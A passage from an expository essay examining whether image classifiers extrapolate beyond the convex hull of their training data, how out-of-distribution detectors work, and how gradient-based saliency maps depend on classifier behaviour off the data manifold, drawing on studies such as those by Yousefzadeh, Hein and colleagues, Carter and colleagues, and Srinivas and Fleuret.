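Suppose all the data lie on a ring. The centre is in the convex hull because it is the average of any two opposite points, but no data ever occur there. Ordinary new points on the ring lie outside the convex hull of the training points. A point above the plane of the ring lies outside the affine hull as well.

Photographs are much like the ring. The average of a training photograph of a cat and one of a dog lies in the hull, but hardly any photographer would upload such a double exposure. However, Yousefzadeh and Mollick mention a method that averages two or three training images along with their labels and trains on the results, which brings such blends into the training distribution.

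The mean of all the training images is a more extreme case. It lies deep in the hull but is a blur that resembles no photograph. Two CIFAR-10 training images are on average 4,838 units apart, so the root-mean-square distance from a training image to the mean is at least $4{,}838/\sqrt{2} \approx 3{,}420$ units. Yousefzadeh and Mollick put the average distance from a test image to the hull at 10% of the hull's diameter, or about 1,360 units. Probability density doesn't help here either. A Gaussian distribution is densest at its centre, but in thousands of dimensions almost no samples land near it. "Out of distribution" therefore has to refer to a region that the process almost never reaches, whatever the density at a single point.

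Unlike the mean image, an ordinary test photograph lies outside the hull and comes from the same process as the training data. None of the 10,000 test images in CIFAR-10 lay inside the hull. If an event never occurs in $n$ independent trials, its probability is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, so a new photograph from the same source has less than a 0.03% chance of landing in that hull. Apart from the training images themselves, an image found there is more likely to be a computed blend than a photograph.

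Covering part of a test photograph with a grey square doesn't change whether the photograph lies in the convex hull of the training data. If the uncovered part lies outside the hull of the same crop from every training image, the whole picture lies outside the hull of the full training images, whatever the colour of the square. In measurements by Balestriero and colleagues, even small patches lay outside the hull of the matching training patches. The square does take the picture off the manifold and, unless training included such squares, out of the distribution.

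| Image | In the convex hull | In the affine hull | Near the manifold | In distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of a cat and a dog photograph | yes | yes | no | no |
| Mean training image | yes | yes | no | no |
| Ordinary test photograph | almost never | yes | yes | yes |
| Test photograph with a grey square | almost never | yes | no | no |
| Liver scan, for a CIFAR-10 classifier | almost never | yes | yes | no |
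| Coloured static | almost never | yes | no | no |

Lying in the convex hull is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for an image to be familiar. Moving test images to the nearest point of the hull made Yousefzadeh's network less accurate. Yousefzadeh and Mollick report that these projected images usually look vague, and that a person would struggle to classify them without seeing the originals.

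### Do networks only interpolate?

Elton (2020), in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, holds that deep networks work by interpolating between nearby data points and cannot extrapolate outside their training distribution. A year later, Balestriero and colleagues concluded that networks almost always extrapolate, and do it well. These claims seem to conflict because the two papers use "interpolate" and "extrapolate" in different senses.

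Elton means local fitting. He borrows an example from Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, who fitted a very flexible model to noisy points from a parabola. The model follows the points closely, much as a nearest-neighbour method would, but does not learn the rule $y = x^2$, so it has no basis for predictions beyond the last data point. Balestriero and colleagues mean the convex hull and make no claim about how the network produces its answer.

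A network can fit locally while extrapolating geometrically. Put 100 training points at equal distances around a ring of radius 1 and add a new point on the ring, halfway between two of them. Its nearest neighbours are 0.031 away, and a local method will predict well there, but the new point is outside the hull by $1 - \cos(\pi/100) \approx 0.0005$. With a single input variable, as in the parabola example, a point outside the hull has all its neighbours on one side, but with thousands of variables it can have neighbours in different directions.

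Extrapolation in the geometric sense does not require a change of distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) notes that data of high intrinsic dimension require extrapolation even when training and test examples come from the same distribution, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its boundary. In a footnote, the paper reports finding no definition of interpolation or extrapolation in the machine-learning literature, which helps explain the confusion.

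Balestriero and colleagues conclude that hull membership does not indicate how well a model will perform on new data, and they call for better geometric definitions. Membership is a yes-or-no property that hardly varies, so it can't predict much, but distance from the hull might still matter.

Yousefzadeh argues that it does. In his 2021 study of training-set hulls, he says the distances are too large to dismiss as noise and that moving an image to the hull means changing the objects in it. The average distance of 1,360 units is 28% of the average distance between two training images, so CIFAR-10 test images lie well outside the hull, whereas the new point on the ring was only slightly outside. Yousefzadeh and Mollick contrast this with a credit-risk data set from the company FICO, where only 54% of test cases lay outside the hull, by an average of 1.5% of its diameter. They note that deep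 networks beat simple models on CIFAR-10 but not on the FICO data, and suggest that the amount of extrapolation explains the difference. The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from only two data sets, which differ in almost every respect.

Distance in pixel space is also a crude measure of how unusual an image is. Yousefzadeh and Mollick report that the test images farthest from the CIFAR-10 hull were mostly very white or very black, because those are the extremes of pixel space. Yousefzadeh acknowledges that changing the background behind a cat, or moving the cat across the picture, can move an image a long way in pixel space.

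Distance from the hull is more informative in a network's last hidden layer. Yousefzadeh compared each test image's distance from the hull in that layer with its distance from the nearest decision boundary, the surface where the top label changes. The hull was closer for 78.3% of the images. One exception, a picture of a bird with parallel wires above and below it, was 2.143 units from the hull but only 0.3745 from a boundary. After he erased the wires, the picture was 0.605 from the hull and 1.225 from the nearest boundary. All the test images lay outside the hull in this layer too, so checking only whether an image was inside or outside would not have singled this one out.

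### A warning light

Elton also proposes that AI systems carry a "warning light" that comes on when an input falls outside the range where the model works. He takes the idea from chemistry, where researchers who predict the properties of molecules from their structure call that range the applicability domain and have developed several ways to define it. As an illustration, Elton suggests computing the convex hull of the training inputs and alerting the user when a new input falls outside it. He recommends first reducing the number of dimensions if there are very many, and leaves a proper analysis for computer vision to later work.

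Without that reduction, the hull check would have flagged every test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Barbiero and colleagues call computing the hull "ultimately useless" once the dimensions outnumber the observations. Reducing the dimensions does reduce false alarms. Based on measurements by Balestriero and colleagues, the check would flag 5% to 19% of ordinary images with 10 numbers per image, 48% to 88% with 20, and 78% or more with 30. The alarm rate therefore depends largely on the number of dimensions someone chooses.

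When out-of-distribution inputs are rare, most alarms are false even at the lowest of these rates. If one input in a hundred is out of distribution and the detector flags all of them, about one alarm in six is genuine at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and about one in twenty at 19%.

A test that flags inputs outside the training data's convex hull would miss some strange inputs. It would certainly miss the cat-dog blend and the mean image, which stay inside the hull under any linear dimensionality reduction. Balestriero and colleagues tested only ordinary images, so their figures show how often the test would raise false alarms, but not how often it would miss strange inputs.

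An adversarial image is one that somebody has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. Yousefzadeh found that standard methods for making these images move them closer to the hull in the last hidden layer. In one case, the distance from the hull fell from 0.845 to 0.640, while the distance from the nearest decision boundary fell from 2.494 to 0.0001. Distance from the hull would therefore make the altered image seem more familiar than the original. However, a simple threshold on distance from the decision boundary detected all the adversarial images in his test.

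Yousefzadeh and Mollick still argue that distance from the convex hull can help flag out-of-distribution inputs. They found that distance from the MNIST hull separates most MNIST digits from most CIFAR-10 photographs. This is an easy test, because digits on a black background differ from colour photographs in obvious ways.

### King and Zeng's check for counterfactual questions

The hull check has a better record in political science, where there are few variables. *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng, 2006) considers questions such as what would happen if a given country became a democracy. A statistical model will return an answer for any country, even if the imagined case is very unlike the data. King and Zeng wanted to know when the answer comes from the data and when from the choice of model.

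They consider two models, $g_1$ and $g_2$, that fit about equally well at a central point $X^*$ of the data. They assume that neither can change faster than some fixed rate, $L_1$ for the first and $L_2$ for the second. At a new point $x$, each model can have moved away from its value at $X^*$ by at most its rate times the distance, so

$$\|g_1(x) - g_2(x)\| \;\le\; (L_1 + L_2)\,\|x - X^*\| + \|g_1(X^*) - g_2(X^*)\|$$

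The last term is close to zero by assumption, so the upper bound on the models' disagreement grows with distance from the data. Two models may well agree far from the data. The bound is of little practical use for neural networks, because adversarial images show that their outputs can change very quickly over short distances.

King and Zeng used the convex hull as a simple test of whether a question is too far from the data, and checked membership by linear programming. A hypothetical autocratic Poland in 1990 lay inside the hull because the data included autocracies that resembled Poland in other ways, but an autocratic Canada in 1996 lay outside. They also took 5,814 records, each describing one country in one year by six variables, and switched every full democracy to an autocracy and vice versa. Only 28.4% of these hypothetical cases fell inside the hull.

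With six variables and thousands of records, the test separates sensible questions from far-fetched ones. It also avoids a difficulty that Elton's light has with photographs, because King and Zeng were testing hypothetical cases, and it was no surprise that many of them lay outside the convex hull.

King and Zeng knew that they were using the hull as a stand-in for the support of the distribution, meaning the places where data can occur at all. The support gives a more natural definition of extrapolation, but it is difficult or infeasible to estimate with more than a few variables. They justify the hull because, as data accumulate, it comes to equal or contain the support. Once it does, any point outside the hull is also outside the support. That justification fails for CIFAR-10, where the hull of 50,000 photographs contains less than 0.03% of new ones.

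The hull may also contain empty regions, like the middle of the ring. King and Zeng therefore add a distance, adapted from the statistician John Gower, which averages the differences between two cases over all $K$ variables after dividing each by that variable's range $r_k$:

$$G^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|x_k - x_{jk}|}{r_k}$$

King and Zeng count how many real cases $x_j$ lie close to the imagined case $x$. About a quarter of the records lay within 0.1 of a democratic Hungary in 1989, and essentially none lay within 0.1 of a democratic Saudi Arabia in 1996. When a critic objected that the hull can contain holes, regions with no data nearby, they answered in *Detecting Model Dependence in Statistical Inference* (2007) that such cases are probably infrequent in practice. That may be right for countries, but for images, practically the whole hull is far from any data.

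### What out-of-distribution detectors measure

Out-of-distribution detectors, the software that flags unfamiliar images, usually don't check whether an image lies inside the convex hull of the training data. A detector computes one number for each image and rejects the image if the number falls on the wrong side of a threshold. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) compares 21 detectors that work on an already trained classifier, and none of them tests hull membership.

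Some use only the class scores. The simplest takes the highest softmax probability and treats a low value as a sign of an unfamiliar image. Another, called the energy score, uses $\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$, which depends on how high the scores are as well as on how they compare. Other detectors trim the network's internal activity or its weights before computing a score of this kind. The largest group measures distance in the last hidden layer. If $z$ is the image's position there, $\mu_c$ the average position of training images in class $c$, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the training images around those averages, the Mahalanobis distance to class $c$ is

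$$\sqrt{(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu_c)}$$

A nearest-neighbour detector uses the distance to the $k$-th closest training image instead. A few detectors combine distances with class scores.

*CORE* (2026) describes why detectors that use only the class scores can miss unusual images. The scores are a linear function of $z$, so they reflect only the directions that the last layer uses to tell classes apart. An image can be very unusual in every other direction and still get a confident label. Distance-based detectors can detect unusual values in those directions, but *CORE* finds that their performance varies most between older convolutional networks and newer transformers.

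According to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), out-of-distribution detectors that do well on varied collections such as CIFAR and ImageNet do worse when all the training images come from one narrow field, such as medical imaging or industrial inspection.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object to the whole approach. They argue that neither a classifier's uncertainty nor a large distance in a hidden layer is the same thing as an unfamiliar image. For example, a classifier can be uncertain about an in-distribution image, such as a blurred photograph that could show either a wolf or a husky, and confident about an out-of-distribution one, such as the liver scan labelled "truck". They find that larger models, more data and combined scores do not remove the mismatch. Generative models, which try to estimate how probable an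 image is, have fundamental limitations of their own.

Rozumnyi and colleagues found that detectors still miss many images that belong to none of a classifier's classes. They started with 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabelling project could not place in any of the 1,000 classes. Annotators, helped by language models and reverse image search, identified 655 that clearly showed something else, such as a Denison barb, a small striped fish, that ImageNet had labelled "electric ray". The researchers set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of normal images and counted how many of the 655 it also accepted. Every combination of classifier and detector accepted at least 51% of them. Among classifiers trained on ImageNet labels, the lowest share was 64.4%.

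Rozumnyi and colleagues use "out of distribution" for images that belong to none of the classifier's classes. The term can also mean images that the process behind the training data would almost never produce. In that second sense, their 655 images, which make up 1.3% of the validation set, are in distribution, because ImageNet's own collectors gathered them. A photograph of a dog with a grey square added is the opposite case, because dogs are among the classes but no camera recorded the square. A detector that misses the Denison barb, a fish outside the classifier's classes, might still detect the square.

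## What training leaves undetermined about a classifier's behaviour

Premise 2 holds that training leaves a classifier's behaviour undetermined over most of pixel space. As a claim about what is possible, this is easy to prove. Take a classifier with class scores $f_c$ and any image $z$ outside the training set. Choose $r$ smaller than the distance from $z$ to the nearest training image, and add a cone-shaped bump of height $h$ to one of the scores:

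$$\tilde f_c(x) = f_c(x) + h\,\max\!\big(0,\; 1 - \|x-z\|/r\big)$$

The new classifier gives exactly the same output as the old one on every training image. If $h$ is large enough, it labels $z$ as class $c$, whatever $z$ shows.

*Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021), a survey of exact fitting, explains that when a model has enough adjustable numbers to fit all its training data exactly, continuous families of settings usually do so. Whatever makes training favour some of these settings over others is called inductive bias. Premise 2 therefore matters only if networks trained in practice disagree with one another, which has to be measured.

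### Polynomials and small networks

Yousefzadeh illustrates the problem with two groups of points in a plane. The graph of a seventh-degree polynomial separates them without error. Its roots are −20, −17, −10, −5, 0, 2 and 9, and its leading coefficient is $10^{-5}$.

The curve's values range from about −93 to 29 between its outermost zeros, but reach about 1,250 at $x = 12$. This climb results from choosing a seventh-degree polynomial, and the training points do not require it. If separating new points beyond the hull required a different boundary, the curve would misclassify many of them.

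Changing a polynomial outside the hull while barely changing it inside requires a higher degree. According to *Over-parameterization* (Yousefzadeh, 2022), once the degree is high enough, infinitely many polynomials nearly agree inside the hull but differ outside it. For example, suppose one-dimensional data lie between −1 and 1. Adding $0.01x^{20}$ changes a polynomial by at most 0.01 in that range, but by about 10,500 at $x = 2$. Subtracting the term instead changes the polynomial by the same amount in the opposite direction.

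Yousefzadeh also trained small networks on the points in the plane, using ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Networks with 2, 5 or 10 units could not separate the groups, and repeated training produced the same network each time. Networks with 30 units separated the groups perfectly, but three training procedures gave three different boundaries, which differed outside the hull and, slightly, inside it. As the number of units increased from 50 to 200, more separate boundaries appeared both inside and outside the hull. Yousefzadeh presents these results as pictures and does not measure how far the boundaries moved. Results in two dimensions are also a poor guide to the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10.

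### Confidence far from the data

For ReLU networks of any size, there is a theorem about what happens very far out. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, start from the fact that such a network divides its input space into finitely many convex regions with flat sides. Within each region, every class score is a linear function. Now multiply an image $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, which traces a straight line away from the black image. A straight line cannot re-enter a convex region that it has left, so after finitely many crossings it stays in one region for good. There the score of class $k$ is $\alpha\, v_k \cdot x + a_k$, and the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ pulls ahead at a constant rate. Its probability is

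$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k} e^{-\alpha (v_k - v_l)\cdot x \,+\, a_l - a_k}} \;\longrightarrow\; 1$$

This holds for almost every $x$, provided that no two classes have identical slopes in the region.

Pixel values have a maximum, however, so no real image lies arbitrarily far out, and Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not directly apply to images. They multiplied random noise by growing factors until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 9.9 for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes. Most of the results were not valid images, but when the researchers clipped the values back into the permitted range, at least 98.7% of the images still received more than 95% confidence. Clipping changes the images considerably. If uniform noise is multiplied by 8.1, about 88% of its values hit the maximum, which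 leaves a nearly white image with scattered specks. These networks can therefore be highly confident on strange images within pixel space, although the theorem does not guarantee it.

Another of their experiments bears more directly on premise 2. They retrained each network on a mixture of ordinary images and smoothed noise, and penalised confident answers on the noise and on slightly altered versions of it. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassified 8.87% of test photographs and had an average confidence of 82.5% on noise. The retrained one misclassified 8.44% and had an average confidence of 10.0% on noise, the lowest possible with ten classes. Two networks can therefore have similar accuracy on photographs but very different confidence on noise.

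Whether a classifier is overconfident far from its training data also depends on its design. Hein and colleagues prove that a classifier built from radial basis functions, which are bell-shaped bumps centred on the training images, assigns nearly equal probabilities to all classes there.

*On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026) draws a more sweeping conclusion from the universal approximation theorem, that a network "knows nothing outside the support of the data". The theorem states that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, some network approximates it as closely as desired throughout that region. The paper's conclusion does not follow, because pixel space is closed and bounded, so the theorem covers static as well as photographs. The theorem also concerns only which functions networks can represent, not which of them training will select.

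### Where the 91% figure comes from

An MNIST classifier that is 91% confident about pure noise is a recurring example in writing on this subject. The figure comes from *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). In *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021) use it to argue that explanation methods which alter the image are unreliable, but they credit it to two other papers as well.

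The 91% figure is the average probability of the top class over images of Gaussian noise. The network was small, with three fully connected layers of 256 units. It used GELUs, which are similar to ReLUs but smooth, so the theorem about ReLU networks does not cover it. On uniform noise, the same network averaged 83%. The convolutional MNIST network of Hein and colleagues averaged only 46% on smoothed noise, while *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) describes a network that gave most random images more than 90%. Confidence on noise therefore depends heavily on the network and the kind of noise.

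Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that a classifier's probabilities are misleading when taken at face value, but that comparing them still helps to detect noise. When a digit was paired at random with a noise image, their network gave the digit higher confidence about 90% of the time for Gaussian noise and 99% for uniform noise. In any case, explanation methods mostly query classifiers on photographs with parts missing, which resemble ordinary photographs far more than noise does.

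### Photographs with 95% of their pixels masked

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, used incomplete photographs of this kind to find the fewest pixels a classifier needs to stay confident in its label. They started with a CIFAR-10 photograph and the label a network gave it, then replaced pixels one at a time with the average value over all images, each time choosing the pixel whose loss lowered the network's confidence in that label the least. For photographs that the network had labelled with at least 99% confidence, fewer than 5% of the pixels were enough, on average, to keep its confidence at that level.

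The researchers then reduced every photograph to its last 5% of pixels, about 51 out of 1,024. They tested the original networks on these pixels and also trained new networks only on them. For comparison, they kept a random 5% of the pixels. The table shows percentage accuracy on test images.

| Network | Original network, full photographs | Original network, chosen 5% | Original network, random 5% | New network, chosen 5% | New network, random 5% |
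|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

The original networks assigned slightly higher confidence to the chosen pixels than to the full photographs. Four people who tried to classify 100 of these pixel subsets got 19.2% right on average, compared with roughly 94% for people looking at full CIFAR-10 images.

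The results for ImageNet were similar. Using a faster, gradient-based search, Carter and colleagues found that a standard network, Inception v3, needed on average 9% of an image to stay 90% confident. Many of these pixels were near the border. In an image of a pizza, they traced the plate and the table behind it, and in an image of a traffic light, they were in the sky. Networks trained only on the chosen 10% of each image reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77% for the original network on full images.

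Carter and colleagues conclude that the chosen pixels contain real statistical patterns, since new networks can learn from them. But the choice of pixels may also carry information about the label. The search keeps the pixels that best support the first network's label, which is right more than 92% of the time. A new network could learn to infer that label from which pixels were kept, which would explain why its accuracy came close to the first network's. Randomly chosen pixels don't carry this information, so the 50% to 54% in the last column is a safer estimate of what scattered pixels reveal about the object.

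The study's strongest evidence for premise 2 is that the chosen pixels work for only one network. One ResNet18 classified its own remnants with 94.8% accuracy. Another ResNet18, trained on the same photographs from a different random start, was 25.8% accurate on those remnants, and the other two designs were little better. On full photographs, where each network is about 95% accurate, any two must agree at least 90% of the time. The remnant results exaggerate how much the networks differ in general, because the search selected pixels that suited the first network. On random remnants, all the original networks did equally badly. The results still show that training on the same photographs can leave two networks with very different responses to the same masked image.

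### Saliency maps from 30 versions of one network

If such networks differ on masked photographs, their saliency maps may differ even for an unmasked photograph. *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, 2023) measures how much these maps differ between 30 copies of ResNet18 trained on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, at 128 by 128 pixels. The copies differed only in their random starting weights and in random choices during training, such as the order of the images. Their accuracy ranged from 87.4% to 89.1%.

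For each validation image, the researchers computed one map per network. They then took the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of each pixel's score over the 30 maps, and divided the overall size of one by that of the other:

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mu\|_2}{\|\sigma\|_2}$$

When this signal-to-noise ratio is below 1, the differences between the maps are larger than what they share. The ratio also determines how similar two networks' maps are on average. Similarity here is the expected product of two maps, summed over pixels and divided by their average squared length. It equals $\mathrm{SNR}^2/(1+\mathrm{SNR}^2)$, which is 1 for identical maps and 0 for unrelated ones. The last column applies this formula to the average ratios for ResNet18, so its values are approximate.

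| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 | Similarity of two ResNet18 maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| SHAP | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| LIME | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.75 | 1.17 | 1.25 | 0.58 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 1.37 | 2.36 | 3.17 | 0.85 |

Grad-CAM at the last layer was the most stable method, though its maps are coarse and it usually sets negative scores to zero, which makes the maps look more alike. Woerl and colleagues still found individual cases in which two Grad-CAM maps for the same dog could lead a reader to different interpretations.

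Both sources of randomness contributed. When all the networks started from the same weights, the ratio for plain gradients rose only from 0.69 to 0.83. In a further test on small pictures of clothing, maps were noisier for deeper networks and steadier for wider ones. Adding ReLU units lowered the ratio sharply.

Averaging the maps of $n$ networks improves the ratio by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, or about 5.5 for 30 networks. This suits Woerl and colleagues, who want to learn about the world from a classifier, for example which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumour will develop. Averaging doesn't help explain why a particular classifier made a decision, because the average map doesn't describe any single network.

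These differences also do not show that the maps are unfaithful, because faithful maps should differ if one network relies on a dog's ears and another on its muzzle. Woerl and colleagues suspect that the variation comes partly from such real differences and partly from background noise, but their measurements cannot separate the two. Elton cites a similar result for networks that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, where networks with different random starts were equally accurate but produced different maps. He relates this to what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which many models can be equally accurate yet work quite differently inside.

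### Local fitting and the case against short explanations

Elton goes further and argues that if networks fit their data locally, they contain no small set of general rules, and any explanation short enough for a person to follow misdescribes how they work. This argument would apply even to ordinary photographs and perfectly stable maps.

The claim about local fitting comes from Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*. They trained a network with about 180,600 weights on 10,000 points from a sine curve, with $x$ between −5 and 5. On new points in that range, it predicted values as well as the sine function itself. Outside that range, as far as −15 and 15, its predictions bore no relation to the curve. They trained a second network, designed for sequences, to continue waves with frequencies between 2.5 and 4.5 hertz, leaving out 3 and 4 hertz. It succeeded at those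 two frequencies but failed at 1, 2, 5 and 6 hertz.

*Can neural networks extrapolate?* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect good predictions near the training data and none far away. It discusses a theorem by Pedro Domingos, according to which trained networks behave like kernel machines. These make predictions by comparing a new input with each training example. But the kernel in the theorem is close to the neural tangent kernel, which compares inputs by how changes to the network's weights affect its output for each. Two photographs can be similar by this measure even if their pixels differ greatly, so the theorem doesn't confine good predictions to images with nearly the same pixels as the training images.

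Elton infers from local fitting that networks do not really extract features such as a cat's whiskers, but Hasson and colleagues' own main example makes this doubtful. FaceNet, a face recognition network, turns 145,200 colour values into 128 numbers, chosen to be close together for pictures of the same person. After training on 200 million pictures of 8 million people, it also worked for other people, with 95% to 99% accuracy on common benchmarks. Comparing faces by their 128 numbers is a local procedure, but the network computes those numbers in the same way for every face, including new ones, so it could fit locally at the end and still extract general features earlier on. Hasson and colleagues still expect such a network to do badly on kinds of faces missing from its training data.

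Whether the absence of general rules makes short explanations fail depends on what they are meant to explain. Elton's warning applies to broad accounts of how a network works. Radiologists find the top lumbar vertebra by looking for the last vertebra with ribs and taking the one below it. Elton had trained networks for the same task and found them brittle, so he suspects that they used something cruder, such as a bright object just above the kidneys. A saliency map is meant to explain only one prediction for one image. A function with no simple overall rule can still be simple near one point, which is the assumption behind LIME.

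Elton's conclusion also leaves out how strongly training narrows the choice of functions. Hasson and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained the same network twice on the same pictures, once with correct labels and once with shuffled ones. It fitted both sets almost perfectly, but could classify new pictures only when trained with correct labels. They attribute the difference to structure in the world, which a network can exploit if the data are dense and varied enough and if training includes regularisation, which discourages erratic solutions. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* adds that standard training methods seem to favour simpler and more stable solutions, which may be why very large networks often generalise better than medium-sized ones. The ResNet18 networks trained by Carter and colleagues correctly classified about 95% of new CIFAR-10 photographs,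 compared with the 10% expected from guessing. There is no reason to expect such accuracy from an arbitrary function that fits the training set.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* takes a position between Elton and his critics on whether networks learn general rules. Its "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis" is that networks often learn internal models of real regularities, but that these models are usually fragments, each reliable in its own area, and seldom combine into a few reusable principles. If the hypothesis is right, a short explanation could be accurate for one group of images and wrong for another.

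The three network designs that Carter and colleagues tested scored 69% to 75% on CIFAR-10-C, a collection of CIFAR-10 test photographs altered by noise, blur and other damage. The networks had not trained on such damage, and they scored some 20 percentage points below their accuracy on clean photographs but far above chance. These results contradict another claim Elton made in 2020, that networks "have no hope of extrapolating outside their training distribution". They also refute the strong version of premise 2, that networks can handle only inputs very close to their training data. The networks were small and had 50,000 training images, so their scores can't be used to predict how the much larger vision models of 2026 would perform.

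A network's response to damaged photographs also depends on whether it was trained on any. When Carter and colleagues blanked out a random fifth of the pixels in every image during both training and testing, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose to between 75% and 80%, while accuracy on the undamaged test set fell by one to three points.

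## Explanations built from gradients and paths

According to Premise 3, attribution methods depend on the classifier's behaviour in places where training leaves it undetermined. This applies even to the plain gradient, which needs only the original photograph and no darkened or partly covered copies, because each entry of the gradient describes what happens to the classifier's output when one colour value changes and all the others stay fixed. Cameras hardly ever record such a change.

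### Two functions that agree on all the data

Suppose that pictures have only two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and that every picture that can ever occur has $x_2 = 0$. Compare two class scores:

$$f(x) = x_1 \qquad\qquad g(x) = x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

They are equal on the line $x_2 = 0$, so their outputs match on every training and test picture. Their gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 10)$. A saliency map for $g$ would mark the second pixel as ten times as important as the first, although the second pixel never varies.

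With Integrated Gradients, the result depends on the baseline. These are the attributions of the two pixels for the picture $(1, 0)$:

| Baseline | Attributions for $f$ | Attributions for $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| $(0, 1)$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, -10)$ |

The path from $(0, 0)$ runs along the data, and $x_2$ gets no credit because it doesn't change. The path from $(0, 1)$ crosses a region with no data while $x_2$ falls from 1 to 0, which lowers $g$ by 10.

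The same holds for curved manifolds. If two smooth functions agree everywhere on a manifold, they have the same slope in every direction along it. At a given image, these directions form the tangent space, the flat space that touches the manifold there. In directions that leave the manifold, the slopes can differ by any amount. If the manifold has $k$ dimensions and pixel space has $d$, data on the manifold can therefore fix only $k$ components of the gradient. The other $d-k$ remain free, and these are nearly all the components when $k$ is much smaller than $d$. A real training set fixes even less, since it contains only finitely many points of the manifold.

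The gradient $(1, 10)$ describes $g$ correctly, because raising $x_2$ would raise the score. It misleads only a reader who wants to know why $g$ gives real pictures different scores. Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022), in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, cite published work in which researchers used this freedom off the manifold to produce misleading maps.

### What a classifier's gradient reflects

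Score gradients are ambiguous on the manifold too, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Add the same function $a(x)$ to every class score. The softmax probabilities stay the same for every picture in pixel space, because the extra factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{f_c(x)+a(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)+a(x)}} = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}$$

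However, the gradient of each score changes by $\nabla a(x)$. The usual training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it has the same value for every version of the scores. Taking the gradient of a probability removes this ambiguity, but not the one illustrated by $f$ and $g$.

If score gradients could look like anything, it is puzzling that those of ordinary networks often trace the object. Srinivas and Fleuret propose an explanation based on reading the scores as a model of the images themselves. Define a joint probability density over images and classes by $p(x, c) = e^{f_c(x)}/Z$, where $Z$ is a constant. Bayes' rule then gives back exactly the softmax probabilities. With equally common classes, the score gradient becomes

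$$\nabla f_c(x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid c)$$

which is the direction in which the picture becomes more typical of class $c$ under this implicit density. Their hypothesis is that gradients look meaningful when the implicit density resembles the true distribution of images in the class.

To test this, they trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 in four ways: with ordinary training, with an added term (score matching) that pulls the implicit density towards the data, with a term that pushes it away, and with a penalty on large gradients. They then generated pictures of a class by starting from random inputs and following each network's gradients uphill, and had an independent network classify the results.

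| Training | Accuracy on test photographs (%) | Generated pictures classified as intended (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0 | 59.5 |
| Density pulled towards the data | 72.2 | 72.8 |
| Density pushed away from the data | 74.9 | 16.4 |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.6 | 80.1 |

The saliency maps followed the same pattern. When the researchers removed the pixels with the smallest gradients, accuracy fell least for the networks trained with score matching or a gradient penalty, and most for the network whose density they had pushed away from the data.

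Those two networks might tolerate missing pixels better, so Srinivas and Fleuret also used all four sets of maps to remove pixels from pictures shown to the ordinary network. Maps from the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks identified its unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. This is good evidence that readable gradients contain information about images, but it is a problem for anyone who wants a gradient map to describe one particular network, since maps from other networks worked better. The paper advises against using score gradients to interpret classifiers. Where they must be used, it recommends using only networks trained with one of the two helpful terms.

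### How much of a gradient lies along the manifold

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how much of an attribution $E$ lies in the tangent space. They projected $E$ onto that space and compared lengths:

$$\frac{\|\mathrm{proj}_{T_x} E\|}{\|E\|}$$

The ratio is 1 for an attribution entirely along the manifold and 0 for one entirely across it. A random vector scores about $\sqrt{k/d}$.

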